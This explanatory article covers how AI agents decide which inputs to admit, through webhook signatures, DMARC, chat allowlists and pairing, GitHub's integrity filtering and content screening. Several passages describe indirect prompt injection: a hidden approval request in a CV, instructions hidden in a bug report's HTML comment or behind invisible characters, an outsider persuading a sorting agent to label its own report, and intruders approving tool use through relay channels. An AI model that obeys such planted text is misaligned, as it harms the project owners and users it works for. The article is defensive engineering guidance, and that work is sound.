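# Signal admission and event ingress: how AI agents decide which inputs to accept

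## What reaches an agent and where it can be refused

An AI agent is a system in which an AI model chooses actions and carries them out through tools or machinery. A coding agent edits files and runs tests; a self-driving car steers and brakes. Most software agents have a large language model at their core, and *AgentSys* (2026), a paper on securing them, lists planning, tool use and memory as the parts around it. Signal admission is the part of the design that determines which inputs the agent may act on. It covers whether an email may start the agent, whether the model may read a web page that a stranger wrote, and whether a car should accept a position fix that puts it in the middle of a river.

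Outside signals and events enter the system at its ingress, which may be a chat account, a mailbox, a network port or a camera. An event is a message announcing that something has happened, and it may start the agent without a person asking. A perception module sits between the ingress and the part of the agent that makes decisions, and converts input into a form that part can use. In the factory designs that *Integrating Large Language Model Agents with Digital Twins for Industrial Autonomous Systems* (2026) covers, middleware attached to a digital twin (a software replica of the plant) does this conversion. It writes each change in the machinery as a time-stamped line of text and publishes it to a shared log. Each agent subscribes to the topics its role requires. The results of its actions go into the log as new events, so some of what the agent perceives comes from its own earlier work.

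An admission rule determines whether the system accepts, alters, labels, holds or refuses an input. It matters most for untrusted input, meaning input that someone without authority over the agent could have written or altered.

### Fetched and pushed input

An agent fetches some input itself by opening a web page, searching a folder or calling a tool. Other input arrives because someone outside sent it. Machines usually send such input to each other through webhooks. GitHub's documentation page *About webhooks* explains that a program registers an address once, and GitHub sends an HTTP request with the details to that address whenever the chosen kind of event occurs. The alternative is polling, in which the program checks at intervals whether anything has changed.

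When outsiders push input to an agent, they control when it arrives. Anyone can open a bug report on a public project, and GitHub's *Example*, a guide to automated maintenance, warns that each report can trigger an agent run that someone has to pay for. When an agent fetches input, it chooses when and where to look, which can make the material seem safer than it is, because the agent doesn't control who wrote the page. *AGENTSEC08-BP01 Multi-layer input validation and prompt injection defense*, guidance from Amazon's cloud business, AWS, says retrieved external content is the entry point developers most often miss when they validate only the user's messages, though it gives no count to support that ranking. *ARGUS* (Weng, Feng and colleagues, 2026) lists six routes by which outside text enters an agent's working context: retrieved documents, tool results, tool descriptions, stored memories,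 installed skills (packages of instructions that extend the agent) and messages from other agents.

An item can also be fetched first and then pushed to the agent. The Telegram plugin for Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, polls Telegram for new messages and pushes each one into a session that is already running, according to Anthropic's *Channels reference*.

### The path of an event

Suppose a public software project runs a maintenance agent that sorts bug reports, investigates failures and proposes fixes. The agent receives four inputs. A stranger has opened a bug report. A maintainer, one of the people in charge of the project, has commented under the report and asked the agent to look into it. The build server has sent a webhook reporting that the main version of the code no longer compiles. Someone has emailed from an unfamiliar address, claiming that the latest release has a security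 hole and attaching a patch. GitHub describes an agent of this kind, Repo Assist, which runs on every new issue (a bug report or request) and every new pull request (a proposed change to the code), and sorts them before any agent that edits code begins work.

The build-failure webhook is almost the same as one Anthropic documents. It arrives as an HTTP request at a channel, Anthropic's name for a small server that runs beside the agent. The network can refuse the request at this point. Anthropic's sample server listens only on the machine's internal address, so no other computer can reach it directly. A project that must accept outside requests can limit their rate instead, and GitHub lets maintainers cap how many runs a workflow may start within a sliding window of time.

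The software then checks the sender by comparing an account or a cryptographic signature with what it expects. The chat plugins that Anthropic has approved keep an allowlist of approved senders and refuse all others. The sample webhook server, in its minimal form, does not check senders and forwards every request that reaches its port.

Code then parses the request into a body, here a sentence about the failed build with a link to the log, and named fields such as severity and run number. A parser can reject a malformed message outright or remove parts of it. In Anthropic's format, field names may contain only letters, digits and underscores, and the software discards any field whose name contains other characters without reporting an error. If a build server sends the run number in a field called "run-id", the agent doesn't receive it because the name contains a hyphen.

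Then the system decides whether to start the agent. A Claude Code session is already running, so the event joins a queue, and if several arrive while the agent is busy, they reach the model together on its next turn. In GitHub Actions, GitHub's automation service, a file in the project lists the kinds of event that start a run and any conditions on who caused them. *Demystifying and Detecting Agentic Workflow Injection Vulnerabilities in GitHub Actions* (Wang, Hou and colleagues, 2026) reports that only 21 of 1,033 reusable components in the AI category offered a setting that checks who is calling. The figure makes practice look somewhat worse than it is, since the most popular component, which appears in 5,212 of the 13,392 workflows collected, is among the 21. The paper also identifies 881 workflows in which text from outsiders had a path through a model to a consequential operation. An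 effective guard blocked that path in 362 of them, or 41%.

Once the agent starts, software assembles the text that the model will read. *AgenTEE* (2026), a design for running agents on small devices, treats building and labelling this text as a central duty of an agent. The system prompt contains the trusted instructions, while the user prompt contains the request, the history so far and any external data, some of it possibly hostile. Anthropic's software wraps the build message in a tag that names its source, and takes that name from the server's configuration so that the sender cannot choose it. The software can also leave material out. Many workflows copy an issue's title and body into the prompt, next to the maintainers' instructions. Wang and colleagues recommend passing only the issue's number and letting the agent fetch the text through a restricted command. The issue's text still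 reaches the model, but as the result of a tool call, which a filter can examine first.

The model then reads the assembled text and proposes an action, though it may decline if it has been trained to recognise suspicious requests. If the model proposes an action, ordinary software can still block the action before it runs. Under GitHub's scheme, maintainers declare in advance which changes an agent may make, such as adding a label or posting a comment, and the runtime blocks anything else. *MAS-Guard* (2026), a research system, blocks user messages and tool results that it judges to be attacks, but asks for confirmation of tool calls that it judges sensitive and unintended. It skips the tool-call check only when the tool's definition explicitly marks the tool as read-only. It does not yet check newly registered tools, the agent's own replies, or additions to the database from which the agent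 retrieves documents.

Refusing an input early takes little compute because no model has run yet, but the decision has to be based on very little information, perhaps an address and a signature. Once a tool call is pending, the software can check exactly what the agent proposes to do, though by then the model has read everything that got past the earlier steps.

### Who may start the agent, and what the model may read

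The maintainer's comment in the example raises a difficulty that the webhook does not. The maintainer is entitled to start the agent, but the agent cannot investigate the bug without reading the report from the stranger who began the thread. OpenClaw's *Access control and allowlists*, part of the manual for an agent that people reach through chat apps, distinguishes trigger authorization, which determines who or what may start the agent, from context visibility, which determines what the model may read once the agent has started, including quoted messages and earlier parts of a thread. A system can restrict triggers strictly while restricting context loosely, and by default OpenClaw passes this surrounding text to the model as received.

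A sensible policy for the maintenance agent might look like this:

| Input | May it start the agent? | May the model read it? |
|---|---|---|
| Stranger's bug report | Yes, but only to sort it | Yes, since the agent cannot sort what it cannot read |
| Maintainer's comment | Yes | Yes, and the rest of the thread comes with it |
| Build-failure webhook | Yes, if it came from the build server | Yes, though the log may quote code or messages that outsiders wrote |
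| Email from an unfamiliar address | No | Only after a maintainer has approved it |

An event can also reach the model without triggering a run. *Do Proactive Agents Need an LLM to Decide When to Act?* (2026) concerns assistants that watch what a user is doing and offer help unasked. Each time the model runs, it receives the last five events of the session, including events that did not trigger the run. An event too minor to trigger a run can therefore still influence how the assistant responds to a later one.

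GitHub limits what an agent can see through a control it calls integrity filtering. GitHub Next's *Control what your agentic workflows see with integrity filtering* traces the idea to maintainers' existing habit of considering who wrote a piece of text and whether a maintainer has endorsed it. The software gives each item an integrity level, which grades how far to trust its origin. From highest to lowest, the levels are merged (code already accepted into the project), approved (content from owners, members and collaborators), unapproved (content from contributors, including first-time ones), none (everyone else) and blocked. According to GitHub, a gateway intercepts the agent's requests for GitHub content, removes every item below the chosen level before the model sees it, and logs the removal. A maintainer can use one label to raise an item to "approved" and another to lower it to "none",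 and the lowering label takes precedence if an item carries both. Public projects get the "approved" threshold by default, while private ones have no filter unless someone sets it.

In the example, the default lets the maintainer's comment through but removes the stranger's report, so the agent has a properly authorized instruction to investigate a bug but cannot read the report. The maintainer has to label the report before the agent can see it. GitHub's guide lowers the threshold to "unapproved" for Repo Assist, on the grounds that a sorting agent should see all incoming content so that nothing disappears unnoticed. But under GitHub's definitions, a report from someone with no earlier tie to the project ranks at "none", so the gateway would still remove it.

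### Outcomes and errors

An admission rule can drop an input, hold it until someone approves it, remove part of it, label it and pass it on, or accept it unchanged. Silent drops make faults harder to find later. Anthropic's software returns no error to a channel whose events it drops, which hides the drop from intruders but also from legitimate senders such as a build server. GitHub's log lets a maintainer find out afterwards what the agent never saw. Holding suits the email in the example, because a maintainer can read it before the agent does. Labelling works best when the software keeps a provenance label, a record outside the model of where a piece of data came from, so that later checks don't depend on the model to remember the source.

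A system can make two errors when deciding whether to admit an input. False acceptance is letting in an input it should have refused, such as a bug report with a hidden instruction that the agent then obeys. False refusal is refusing an input it should have let in, such as an email from a security researcher who has found a real flaw. Dropping that email would leave every user of the software at risk. Weng and colleagues measure the first error as the share of attacked tasks in which the attacker gets the intended result, and the second as the share of harmless tasks in which the defence blocks at least one action.

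Making a test stricter usually reduces false acceptances but increases false refusals. Over time, too many false refusals can lead to more false acceptances. AWS warns that filters with vague definitions block so much legitimate content that teams weaken them or switch them off. For lower-risk content, AWS recommends having the filter return a confidence score and letting the application decide what to do. For suspected attacks, it advises blocking even on a weak match.

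### Indirect prompt injection

Much of the worry about false acceptance concerns indirect prompt injection, in which someone places text in material the agent reads so that the model treats it as an instruction. The attacker only needs a way to write something the agent will later read, without an account on the system or access to the agent. In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, published in December 2025, David C, a technical director at the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, gives the example of a recruiter's system that scores CVs, where a candidate hides a sentence in the CV telling the model to approve it. In the maintenance example, the bug report is the natural place for such a sentence. Wang and colleagues confirmed 496 exploitable workflows on GitHub, and in 429 of them (86.5%) the outsider's text could enter through the title or body of an issue.

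The comparison in David C's title is with an older attack on databases. If a website pastes a visitor's input into a database command, the database may run part of that input as a command. Programmers can prevent this with a parameterised query, which sends the command and the visitor's data separately so that the database cannot interpret the data as a command. Language models have no equivalent. A model receives one stream of tokens (words or pieces of words) and predicts the next token from all the ones before it, whether they came from the developer, the user or a stranger's bug report. Tags and system prompts help the model tell these sources apart, but they are also tokens in the same stream.

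In *PROVISO* (2026), an agent at step $t$ holds a history $h_t = (o_1, a_1, \ldots, o_t)$ of observations $o$ and actions $a$, and the model draws its next action from a probability distribution that depends on the whole history, $a_t \sim \pi(\cdot \mid h_t)$. This expression does not record where each observation came from. In the usual design that *AgentSys* describes, the agent appends each round of reasoning, action and observation to its context, so a sentence admitted at step 2 is still there at step 20, when the agent may be about to do something more serious.

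Weng and colleagues explain why an agent can't be forbidden from acting on anything it finds in a document: some requests depend on what the document says. A user who asks an agent to pay the latest electricity bill has not stated the amount or the account, so the agent must take both from the bill. A user who asks it to do what Alice requested in her email leaves the whole choice of action to the email. *PROVISO* proposes that outside material may supply values, such as an amount, but may not change the objective. This rule works well for the bill but less well for Alice's email, or for a bug report that lists the commands needed to reproduce the fault, since the maintainer has asked the agent to run those commands.

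David C concludes that prompt injection may never have a complete fix like the one databases have for injection attacks, and advises designers to limit the damage it can do. He argues from how language models work, without measurements, and does not settle how much training and filtering can reduce the chance of a successful attack.

### Readings from sensors

A vehicle has to make the same decision about sensor readings instead of messages. Its satellite receiver, cameras and wheel sensors each give evidence of where it is and what lies ahead, and sometimes they disagree because of a fault, glare, or a transmitter that imitates the satellites. Often there is no sender to check, as with a camera frame, and a false reading can be correctly formatted. The car also can't hold a frame for approval while moving at speed, so its software has a fraction of a second to discard the reading, give it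 less weight or slow the car down. Turning readings into text, as the factory middleware does, doesn't solve the problem and makes it harder to notice, because a line stating that a valve is closed looks the same whether the sensor is working or stuck.

### Six views of admission

Engineers and researchers disagree about where to focus their effort, and most real systems combine several approaches. One is to verify the sender, accepting input only from approved sources that can prove their identity. Another is to screen the content with a filter that looks for signs of an attack before the agent reads it. For sensors, the established practice is to check that readings are consistent with physics and with one another. A perception model can also reject inputs that differ too much from its training data, since its answers to them deserve little trust. AI developers train the model to judge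 which text to follow as instructions and which to treat only as material to work on. Those who expect some bad input to pass every test limit the consequences by restricting what the agent can do after it reads something untrusted.

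## Accepting input only from verified and approved senders

A sender check compares something attached to an incoming message, such as an account number or a signature, with a value the system already holds. The argument for relying on it is that ordinary code makes the comparison, usually before any model has read the message. An attacker's words can manipulate a language model because they help determine its output. Code that looks up an account number in a list ignores the words, so it refuses an unlisted sender however the message is phrased, and the rule doesn't need updating for new phrasings. GitHub Next contrasts this with filtering by wording, which it calls a cat-and-mouse game. Attackers rephrase, split an attack across several fields or surround it with harmless text, and maintainers have to keep deciding how strict the filter can get before it blocks too much.

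The errors are also easier to trace. When a sender check rejects a message, a person can see which account failed to match, and the same account will fail if it is checked again.

All of this assumes that an attacker cannot fake the value the code compares. To keep the example short, Anthropic's sample code for a Claude Code channel reads the sender's name from a field in the HTTP request and admits anything marked "dev". This check would fail in public use because anyone who can reach the server can write "dev" in that field. According to a comment in the code, a real version would check the user ID supplied by the chat platform.

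### Authentication and authorization

Authentication establishes who sent a message, and authorization determines what that sender may do. The first thing to authorize is whether the sender may start the agent.

In the maintenance example, a verified sender can deliver an event caused by someone who isn't approved. Suppose a webhook from GitHub reports a new comment on a bug report. A valid signature shows that GitHub sent the webhook, but the comment's author may be a stranger with no right to start the agent. The receiving code therefore has to read the author's name from the verified event and check whether that person is allowed to start the agent.

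GitHub's agentic workflows can filter events by their author's "association" with the project, such as owner, member, collaborator or contributor. Maintainers can list the associations whose events should not start a run. The software checks the association before the agent starts, so a skipped run uses no model time. GitHub's sample configuration skips comments from owners, members and collaborators, which makes sense for a moderation agent that doesn't need to police the people who run the project. Because the setting lists who to skip, events from any association the maintainers forget to list can still start the agent, whereas an allowlist would block them.

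### Verifying a webhook

Webhooks usually authenticate with a secret that the sender and receiver have agreed in advance. The sender uses it to compute a signature for each message, and the receiver repeats the computation to see whether it gets the same result. The usual method is HMAC, a way of combining a secret key with a hash function. A hash function such as SHA-256 turns any input into a 256-bit number, and nobody knows a practical way to find an input that produces a chosen number. For a key $K$ and a message $m$, HMAC applies the hash function $H$ twice:

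$$\mathrm{HMAC}(K, m) = H\big((K \oplus \mathit{opad}) \,\|\, H((K \oplus \mathit{ipad}) \,\|\, m)\big)$$

Here $\|$ joins two strings, $\oplus$ is bitwise XOR, $K$ is padded to the hash function's block length, and $\mathit{ipad}$ and $\mathit{opad}$ are fixed patterns of bytes. A single hash of the key followed by the message would be weaker because, with SHA-256, someone who saw the hash of one message could extend that message and compute a correct hash for the longer version without knowing the key.

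Standard Webhooks is a shared specification for such messages. According to Nordic APIs' *Creating Industry Standard Webhooks With Standard Webhooks*, it covers the format of events as well as their signatures, and includes measures that keep verification working while the two sides replace a secret. The automation service Zapier uses it, and Zapier's *Verify signatures* gives the exact string to sign: the message identifier, the timestamp and the raw body, joined by full stops. If the build server in the example followed the same scheme, the project's receiver would handle a build-failure message like this:

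1. It reads the identifier, timestamp and signature from the message's headers and keeps the body exactly as it arrived. If a header is missing, it refuses the message.
2. It joins the identifier, timestamp and body, and computes the HMAC of the result with its own copy of the secret.
3. It compares its result with the signature in the header, using a function that takes the same time whether or not they match.
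4. It checks that the timestamp is close to the current time.
5. It looks up the identifier in a list of recent messages, refuses the message if the identifier is there, and otherwise adds it.
6. Only then does it parse the body and pass the event on.

The receiver needs the raw body because the same data can be written in different ways. JSON, the usual format, allows spaces between items. If a program parses the body and writes it out again before checking it, the spaces may disappear, and a genuine message will then fail the check. GitHub's *Validating webhook deliveries* similarly warns about proxies and load balancers that alter a message on its way to the receiver.

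The third step uses a constant-time comparison because an ordinary one stops at the first character that differs, so a guess whose first ten characters are right takes slightly longer to reject than one that is wrong from the start. GitHub writes its signatures as 64 hexadecimal digits, which allows $16^{64}$ possible signatures, far too many to try. But an attacker who could measure the delay precisely could find the digits one at a time, with at most $16 \times 64 = 1{,}024$ different guesses. Network noise would force the attacker to repeat each guess many times, but the attack could still succeed. GitHub tells developers never to compare signatures with the plain equality operator.

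The timestamp and identifier protect against replay, in which an attacker records a genuine message and sends it again. Svix, which sells webhook software, notes in *Replay attack* that the signature is still valid because the copy is exact. The specification requires the timestamp to fall within some tolerance of the current time, but the receiver's developer chooses the tolerance. Svix's *Timestamp tolerance* gives five minutes as the customary figure, which is used in Svix's own library and in the library of the payments company Stripe. A wider window gives an attacker longer to reuse a message, but if the window is too narrow, the receiver rejects genuine messages when a proxy is slow or two clocks disagree.

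Within the window, only the list of identifiers prevents a replay. Svix recommends storing each identifier for five to ten minutes, since the timestamp check will reject anything older. Ten minutes is safer if the receiver also accepts timestamps slightly ahead of its own clock, because a message stamped five minutes ahead remains acceptable for ten minutes. The signature has to cover the identifier and timestamp as well as the body. Otherwise, an attacker could resend an old message with a new identifier and timestamp.

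GitHub's webhooks offer less protection against replayed messages. GitHub computes the signature from the secret and the payload, and its instructions don't mention a signed timestamp or delivery identifier. Someone who obtained an old build-failure message, perhaps from a log, could send it again a month later and it would pass the signature check. The receiver can prevent this by checking a value inside the signed payload, such as the run number, and refusing any run it has already handled. It would have to store those numbers for as long as a repeated event could do harm.

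Developers can also undo the protection by accepting messages that have no signature. GitHub sends no signature if nobody has configured a secret, so a receiver that checks signatures only when they are present would appear to work, but would accept any forged message without one. GitHub's Python example rejects unsigned requests. GitHub also publishes a test secret and payload with the expected signature, so developers can test their verification code before connecting it to an agent.

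A valid HMAC shows that someone who holds the secret produced the message and that nobody has altered it since. If a developer commits the secret to a public repository, anyone who can read the repository can sign messages as the build server. For this reason, GitHub advises keeping the secret out of repositories and application code.

### What email checks prove

The sender of an email fills in the "From" address and can fake it, so an allowlist of addresses offers little protection unless the addresses are verified. Mail servers use three connected checks, SPF, DKIM and DMARC, which all rely on records that a domain's owner publishes in the DNS, the internet's directory of domain names.

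With SPF (Sender Policy Framework), a domain's owner publishes a list of servers that may send mail for the domain. The receiving server takes the domain from the return address given during delivery and checks whether the sending server is on that domain's list. With DKIM (DomainKeys Identified Mail), the sending side signs the message with a private key, and the receiver verifies the signature with a public key published by the domain that the signature names.

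Neither check is directly tied to the "From" address that a person sees. Suppose an attacker owns attacker.example and sends the maintenance agent an email that appears to come from alice@project.example. The attacker can use attacker.example in the return address and sign the message with that domain's key. SPF and DKIM both pass because they check attacker.example, not project.example.

DMARC (Domain-based Message Authentication, Reporting, and Conformance) closes this gap by requiring the domains to match. The current specification is Herr and Levine's *Domain-Based Message Authentication, Reporting, and Conformance (DMARC)* (2026). It came out on 20 May 2026, along with two companion documents on reporting, and moved the protocol to the Standards Track of the Internet Engineering Task Force, according to *IETF Publishes Updated DMARC Specification* (2026). If $d$ stands for the domain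 that each check examined and $\sim$ means that two domains are "aligned", a message passes under this condition:

$$(\text{SPF passes} \wedge d_{\text{SPF}} \sim d_{\text{From}}) \;\vee\; (\text{DKIM passes} \wedge d_{\text{DKIM}} \sim d_{\text{From}})$$

Strict alignment requires identical domains, while relaxed alignment requires only a shared organizational domain, which is the highest domain in the name that the same organisation administers. A message that passes SPF for mail.project.example and shows project.example in the "From" field meets the relaxed requirement but not the strict one, whereas the forged email fails both.

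The domain's owner can also ask receivers to reject messages that fail DMARC, quarantine them, or do nothing while it collects reports. Receivers don't have to comply, and if the owner has asked them to do nothing, a forged message may well reach the inbox. An email agent therefore can't treat delivery as proof of who sent a message, and should require a DMARC pass before it relies on an address. It will wrongly refuse some messages as a result, since Herr and Levine acknowledge that some authorized messages fail validation.

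A DMARC pass proves only that the domain's owner authorized the use of the domain in that message. Herr and Levine warn that it doesn't make a message safe or worth delivering. DMARC authenticates domains, so it cannot show which person at the domain wrote the message. At a public mail provider, every customer's mail can pass DMARC for the same domain, so an allowlist entry for one customer depends on the provider to stop the others from using that address. DMARC also doesn't check the content, lookalike domains or the display name, which is the free text that mail programs show beside the address. A message from pr0ject.example, spelled with a zero, can pass DMARC for that domain. A stranger can use "Alice, lead maintainer" as a display name with any address. Code that compares full addresses will catch both tricks, but a model that has to judge from the visible text may not.

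In the maintenance example, a DMARC pass on the security report would show the maintainers that the domain is genuine. They would still have to read the patch before letting the agent use it.

### Pairing and allowlists in OpenClaw

Chat platforms authenticate users at login and attach an account ID to each of their messages. The agent's software then has to decide which accounts to accept.

OpenClaw has four policies for direct messages. Under "pairing", the default, an unknown sender receives a code and the agent ignores the message until the owner approves the request. The "allowlist" policy blocks unknown senders without offering a code. "Open" lets anyone write to the agent, but only if the owner has also added a wildcard to the allowlist, which makes it hard to choose by accident. "Disabled" ignores all direct messages.

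Pairing lets people join an allowlist without knowing the account ID their chat platform has given them, which few people know. A colleague who wants access writes to the agent, gets a code and passes it on to the owner. The owner lists the pending requests on the machine that runs OpenClaw and approves the one with that code. OpenClaw then adds the colleague's account to a stored allowlist, which it merges with any entries in the configuration file. Only the owner can approve a request, so a code alone doesn't give a stranger access.

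Codes expire after an hour. If the same person keeps writing, OpenClaw sends no further code until there is a new request, and it holds at most three pending requests per channel. These limits keep strangers' requests from piling up on the owner's list, but three strangers can still take every place for up to an hour and keep a legitimate newcomer out. Plugin developers can turn pairing off for an event, and OpenClaw's guidance is to do so for reactions, button presses and built-in commands.

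In a group chat, the owner can restrict which groups the agent serves and which members may start it, and can require a message to mention the agent. OpenClaw checks the group and sender lists before it looks for a mention. Otherwise, an unlisted member could start the agent by replying to one of its messages, because a reply counts as a mention. Channel developers can reverse the order on busy public platforms to discard irrelevant traffic sooner.

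Defaults vary between channels. OpenClaw's *Security* describes pairing for most direct messages and allowlists for groups, but a few workplace channels, including ClickClack, trust every member of the workspace unless the owner changes the setting. When command permissions follow the channel's allowlist, an empty list leaves commands open to everyone on that channel rather than to no one.

OpenClaw has a separate setting for context visibility, which is "all" by default. If an approved colleague replies to a stranger's message with "please deal with this", the model receives the stranger's message too. Owners can choose "allowlist", which removes surrounding text from unapproved senders, but the agent may then not know what "this" refers to. A third value, "allowlist_quote", does the same but keeps one message that the sender has explicitly quoted. OpenClaw treats reports that the model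 can see strangers' quoted text as requests for tighter settings, not as security flaws, unless the reporter shows that someone crossed a trust boundary.

Approved senders can also affect one another. By default, OpenClaw puts all direct messages into a single session, which suits one person who uses several devices. Once the owner approves a second person, that person's messages become part of the history the model reads when it answers the owner. OpenClaw can give each sender a separate session, and its audit command recommends this when it detects several people writing to the agent. Separate sessions divide only the conversation, so for people who might attack each other, OpenClaw recommends a separate installation for each.

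### Senders and permissions in Claude Code channels

The Telegram and Discord plugins for Claude Code use a similar pairing procedure. The user writes to the bot, receives a code and approves it in the Claude Code session, and the plugin adds the user's account to its allowlist. The iMessage plugin reads the owner's addresses from the Mac's message database and admits them without a code. The owner adds other people by phone number or email address.

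A message from a group chat carries one identifier for the sender and another for the room. Anthropic tells developers to check the sender's identifier against the allowlist. If the code checked the room's identifier instead, every member of an approved group could send text to the model, including people who joined after the owner approved the group. Anyone who can invite members to the room could then add senders without the owner's approval.

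OpenClaw's guidance is less strict. It treats an open policy as normal in a private room where the owner trusts all the members, such as a family chat, and recommends sender lists where strangers can join or post. This is reasonable for a small group whose membership rarely changes, but riskier for an agent with access to a developer's files, such as Claude Code, because one unexpected participant could do serious damage.

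The sender check becomes more important when a channel relays permission prompts. Claude Code asks for approval before it uses certain tools, such as running a command or writing a file. A channel can forward the prompt to the user's phone, where the user replies "yes" or "no" followed by a request ID. Code in the channel recognises the reply and sends the decision to Claude Code without passing it through the model. The prompt also stays open in the terminal, and Claude Code uses whichever answer arrives first.

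An intruder who gets a message into the session can ask the model to run a command, but the model may decline or the user may refuse permission. If relay is enabled, the intruder can also approve the command. Anthropic therefore tells developers to enable relay only on channels that authenticate the sender.

The request ID only links a reply to the request it answers. It doesn't identify the sender, because everyone in the chat where the prompt appears can read the ID and copy it. The ID is five lowercase letters, excluding "l" because it looks like a 1 on a phone. That gives $25^5$, or about 9.8 million, combinations, so an outsider is unlikely to guess the ID of an open request. A reply with the wrong ID has no effect, and a bare "yes" goes to the model as an ordinary message.

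Anthropic warns that anyone who can reply through such a channel can approve tool use, and advises users to allowlist only people they trust with that power. In the approved plugins, one allowlist covers both messages and approvals, so a colleague added only to ask the agent questions can also approve its commands. A team that builds its own channel could keep a second, shorter list for approvals. The preview of the tool's input stops at 200 characters, so the approver may see only part of what they are approving.

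Claude Code also restricts the channels themselves. A server can push messages only if the user has installed it and names it when starting the session. On Anthropic's Team and Enterprise plans, channels stay off until an organisation owner enables them. The feature is still a research preview, and Anthropic says the command syntax and protocol may change.

### GitHub's integrity filtering

Approving senders one by one doesn't work for a public project, where anyone can write and the agent often needs to read what they wrote. GitHub's integrity filtering instead grades each item, from "merged" down to "blocked".

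GitHub first gives each item a base level. Merged pull requests and all commits in the project's main version rank as "merged", whoever wrote them. The "approved" level covers the work of owners, members and collaborators. It also covers pull requests from branches within the project, which outsiders cannot create, and content from recognised bots such as Dependabot, which proposes updates to software components.

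The gateway then goes through a list of rules and applies the first one that fits. If $b(x)$ is the base level of item $x$, its effective level $e(x)$ is:

$$e(x) = \begin{cases} \text{blocked} & \text{if the author is on the blocked list} \\ \text{none} & \text{if the item has a refusal label} \\ \max(b(x), \text{approved}) & \text{if the author is on the trusted list} \\ \max(b(x), \text{approved}) & \text{if the item has an approval label} \\ b(x) & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

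Because of the maximum, trust and approval can raise an item but never lower it. Refusal labels override both, so a maintainer who doubts an item can hide it from the agent without first finding out why someone else approved it. Blocking takes precedence over everything else, and no label can reverse it.

The table shows what happens to six items under "approved", the default minimum for public projects. Maintainers can label only issues and pull requests, so the stranger's text in the table is an issue. They would use a reaction to endorse a single comment.

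| Item | Base level | Rule that applies | Effective level | Can the agent read it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maintainer's comment | Approved | None | Approved | Yes |
| Comment by a contractor on the trusted list who ranks as a contributor | Unapproved | Trusted author | Approved | Yes |
| Stranger's issue with an approval label | None | Approval label | Approved | Yes |
| The same issue after a maintainer adds a refusal label | None | Refusal label | None | No |
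| Stranger's merged code | Merged | None | Merged | Yes |
| Blocked user's issue with an approval label | None | Blocked author | Blocked | No |

A stranger's merged code ranks above a maintainer's comment because, GitHub Next explains, a merged commit cannot change and a maintainer has accepted it into the project, whereas a comment has had no such review. A merged pull request still falls to level "none" if someone gives it a refusal label.

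Maintainers can choose to let reactions change the rank of an issue or comment. A thumbs-up or heart then raises it to "approved", and a thumbs-down or "confused" face lowers it to "none". By default, the reaction counts only if the person who added it ranks as "approved" or higher. For approval labels, GitHub checks only whether the label is present, not who added it. A sorting agent like Repo Assist reads outsiders' text and may add labels. If it could add the approval label, an outsider might write a bug report that persuades it to approve the report and pass it to the agents that edit code, so maintainers should reserve that label for people.

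Private projects have no default minimum, and every item in them has a base level of at least "approved". Setting the minimum to "approved" would therefore remove only items that maintainers had blocked or refused.

A component called a guard turns GitHub's categories into sets of tags, and a second component compares the sets. The agent may read an item only if the item's tags include every tag in the agent's minimum. This rule follows the same principle as Biba's integrity model, an older scheme for keeping less trusted data away from more trusted programs. The second component doesn't interpret the tags, which GitHub Next says will let it add sources such as the issue tracker Jira by writing a new guard, without changing the comparison.

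The full set of rules doesn't apply to the setup steps that some workflows run before the agent starts. These steps may fetch issues from GitHub. A proxy filters what they receive, but it applies only the minimum level and the list of permitted repositories, because the software works out the user lists and labels later. If a maintainer writes an issue and then adds a refusal label to keep it from the agent, a setup step could still fetch the issue, since its base level is "approved". If the step saved the text to a file, the agent could read it there.

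GitHub Next also acknowledges that the scheme depends on the maintainers' accounts being secure. If an attacker takes over one, the gateway will rank the attacker's comments as "approved". When an attacker gets past the sender check in this or another way, GitHub relies on limiting what the agent can do after reading something harmful.

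## Screening content before the agent reads it

Screening examines the text of an input, regardless of who sent it. Many agents can't rely on sender checks alone because their job is to read what strangers write. Agents that sort public bug reports, answer customers, review job applications or search the web would have almost nothing to do if they refused unknown senders. Sender checks also miss a stranger's text when it arrives inside an approved sender's message.

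Developers can also add screening to an existing agent. *Defending Against Prompt Injection with DataFilter* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2025) points out that a company using a commercial model can't retrain it to resist attacks, but can put a filter in front of it. AWS recommends configuring one filter and applying it at every point where text enters the agent's context.

The full procedure has four stages. Ordinary code first parses the input against a declared format, then normalises it so that every reader sees the same characters. A detector then estimates whether the text contains instructions for the agent, and a sanitiser removes any such instructions and keeps the rest.

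Suppose the stranger in the maintenance example reports that the program crashes when it opens a file called "résumé.txt". The report includes the version number, three steps that reproduce the crash and an error log. It also contains two requests for the agent to add an approval label to the report. One is in an HTML comment, which GitHub doesn't display on the page. The other is at the end of the log, with invisible characters inside some of its words.

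### Parsing against a declared format

The project can define a required format for bug reports, which a parser checks before any software interprets their content. The format might require a title of at most 200 characters, a version number made of three integers, an operating system from a short list and a body of at most 20,000 characters. The parser rejects any report that has a missing, extra or repeated field or exceeds a limit.

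The argument for being this strict comes from language-theoretic security (LangSec), which Robert Hansen and Meredith Patterson introduced in 2005. Every program that reads input contains a parser, even if its developers didn't mean to write one, and the inputs it accepts form a language in the mathematical sense. Some languages take more computing power to recognise than others. The more power a language requires, the harder it is to establish what the program will do with every possible input, and LangSec's central hypothesis is that vulnerabilities increase too. Developers should therefore choose the simplest input language that does the job, and the program should act on an input only after confirming that all of it belongs to that language. This reverses Postel's principle, an old internet rule that programs should be liberal in what they accept.

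Simple languages also make it easier to keep two parsers in agreement. If a filter and an agent interpret the same message differently, an attacker can write a message that looks harmless to the filter but has a different effect in the agent. The Android "master key" flaw of 2013 worked this way. Android apps come in ZIP archives, and an attacker could put two files with the same name in one archive. The code that verified the app's signature read one file, while the code that installed the app used the other. JSON has a similar ambiguity, since some parsers keep the first value of a repeated field and others keep the last.

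For regular languages, which simple search patterns can describe, an algorithm can decide whether two descriptions accept exactly the same inputs. No algorithm can do this for all context-free grammars, which are more powerful and can describe nested brackets. A developer who keeps the format simple can therefore verify that two descriptions agree, which might otherwise be impossible to prove.

Parsing does most of the screening for the build-failure webhook. The run number must be an integer and the severity must be "low", "medium" or "high", so neither field can contain a sentence. But the body of a bug report is free text, and parsing cannot separate its descriptions from its requests. According to *PISanitizer* (2025), deciding what to remove requires understanding what the text means. The example report has the right fields and a permitted length, so it passes the parser with both requests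 intact.

### Normalising the text

Normalisation gives the filter, the model and a human reader the same text. Without it, a maintainer who opens the bug report in a browser doesn't see the comment, but the agent may receive the raw text with the comment included. *LlamaFirewall* (Chennabasappa, Nikolaidis and colleagues, 2025), which describes Meta's open-source filters for agents, lists white text on a white background and zero-width characters as other ways to hide an instruction in a document.

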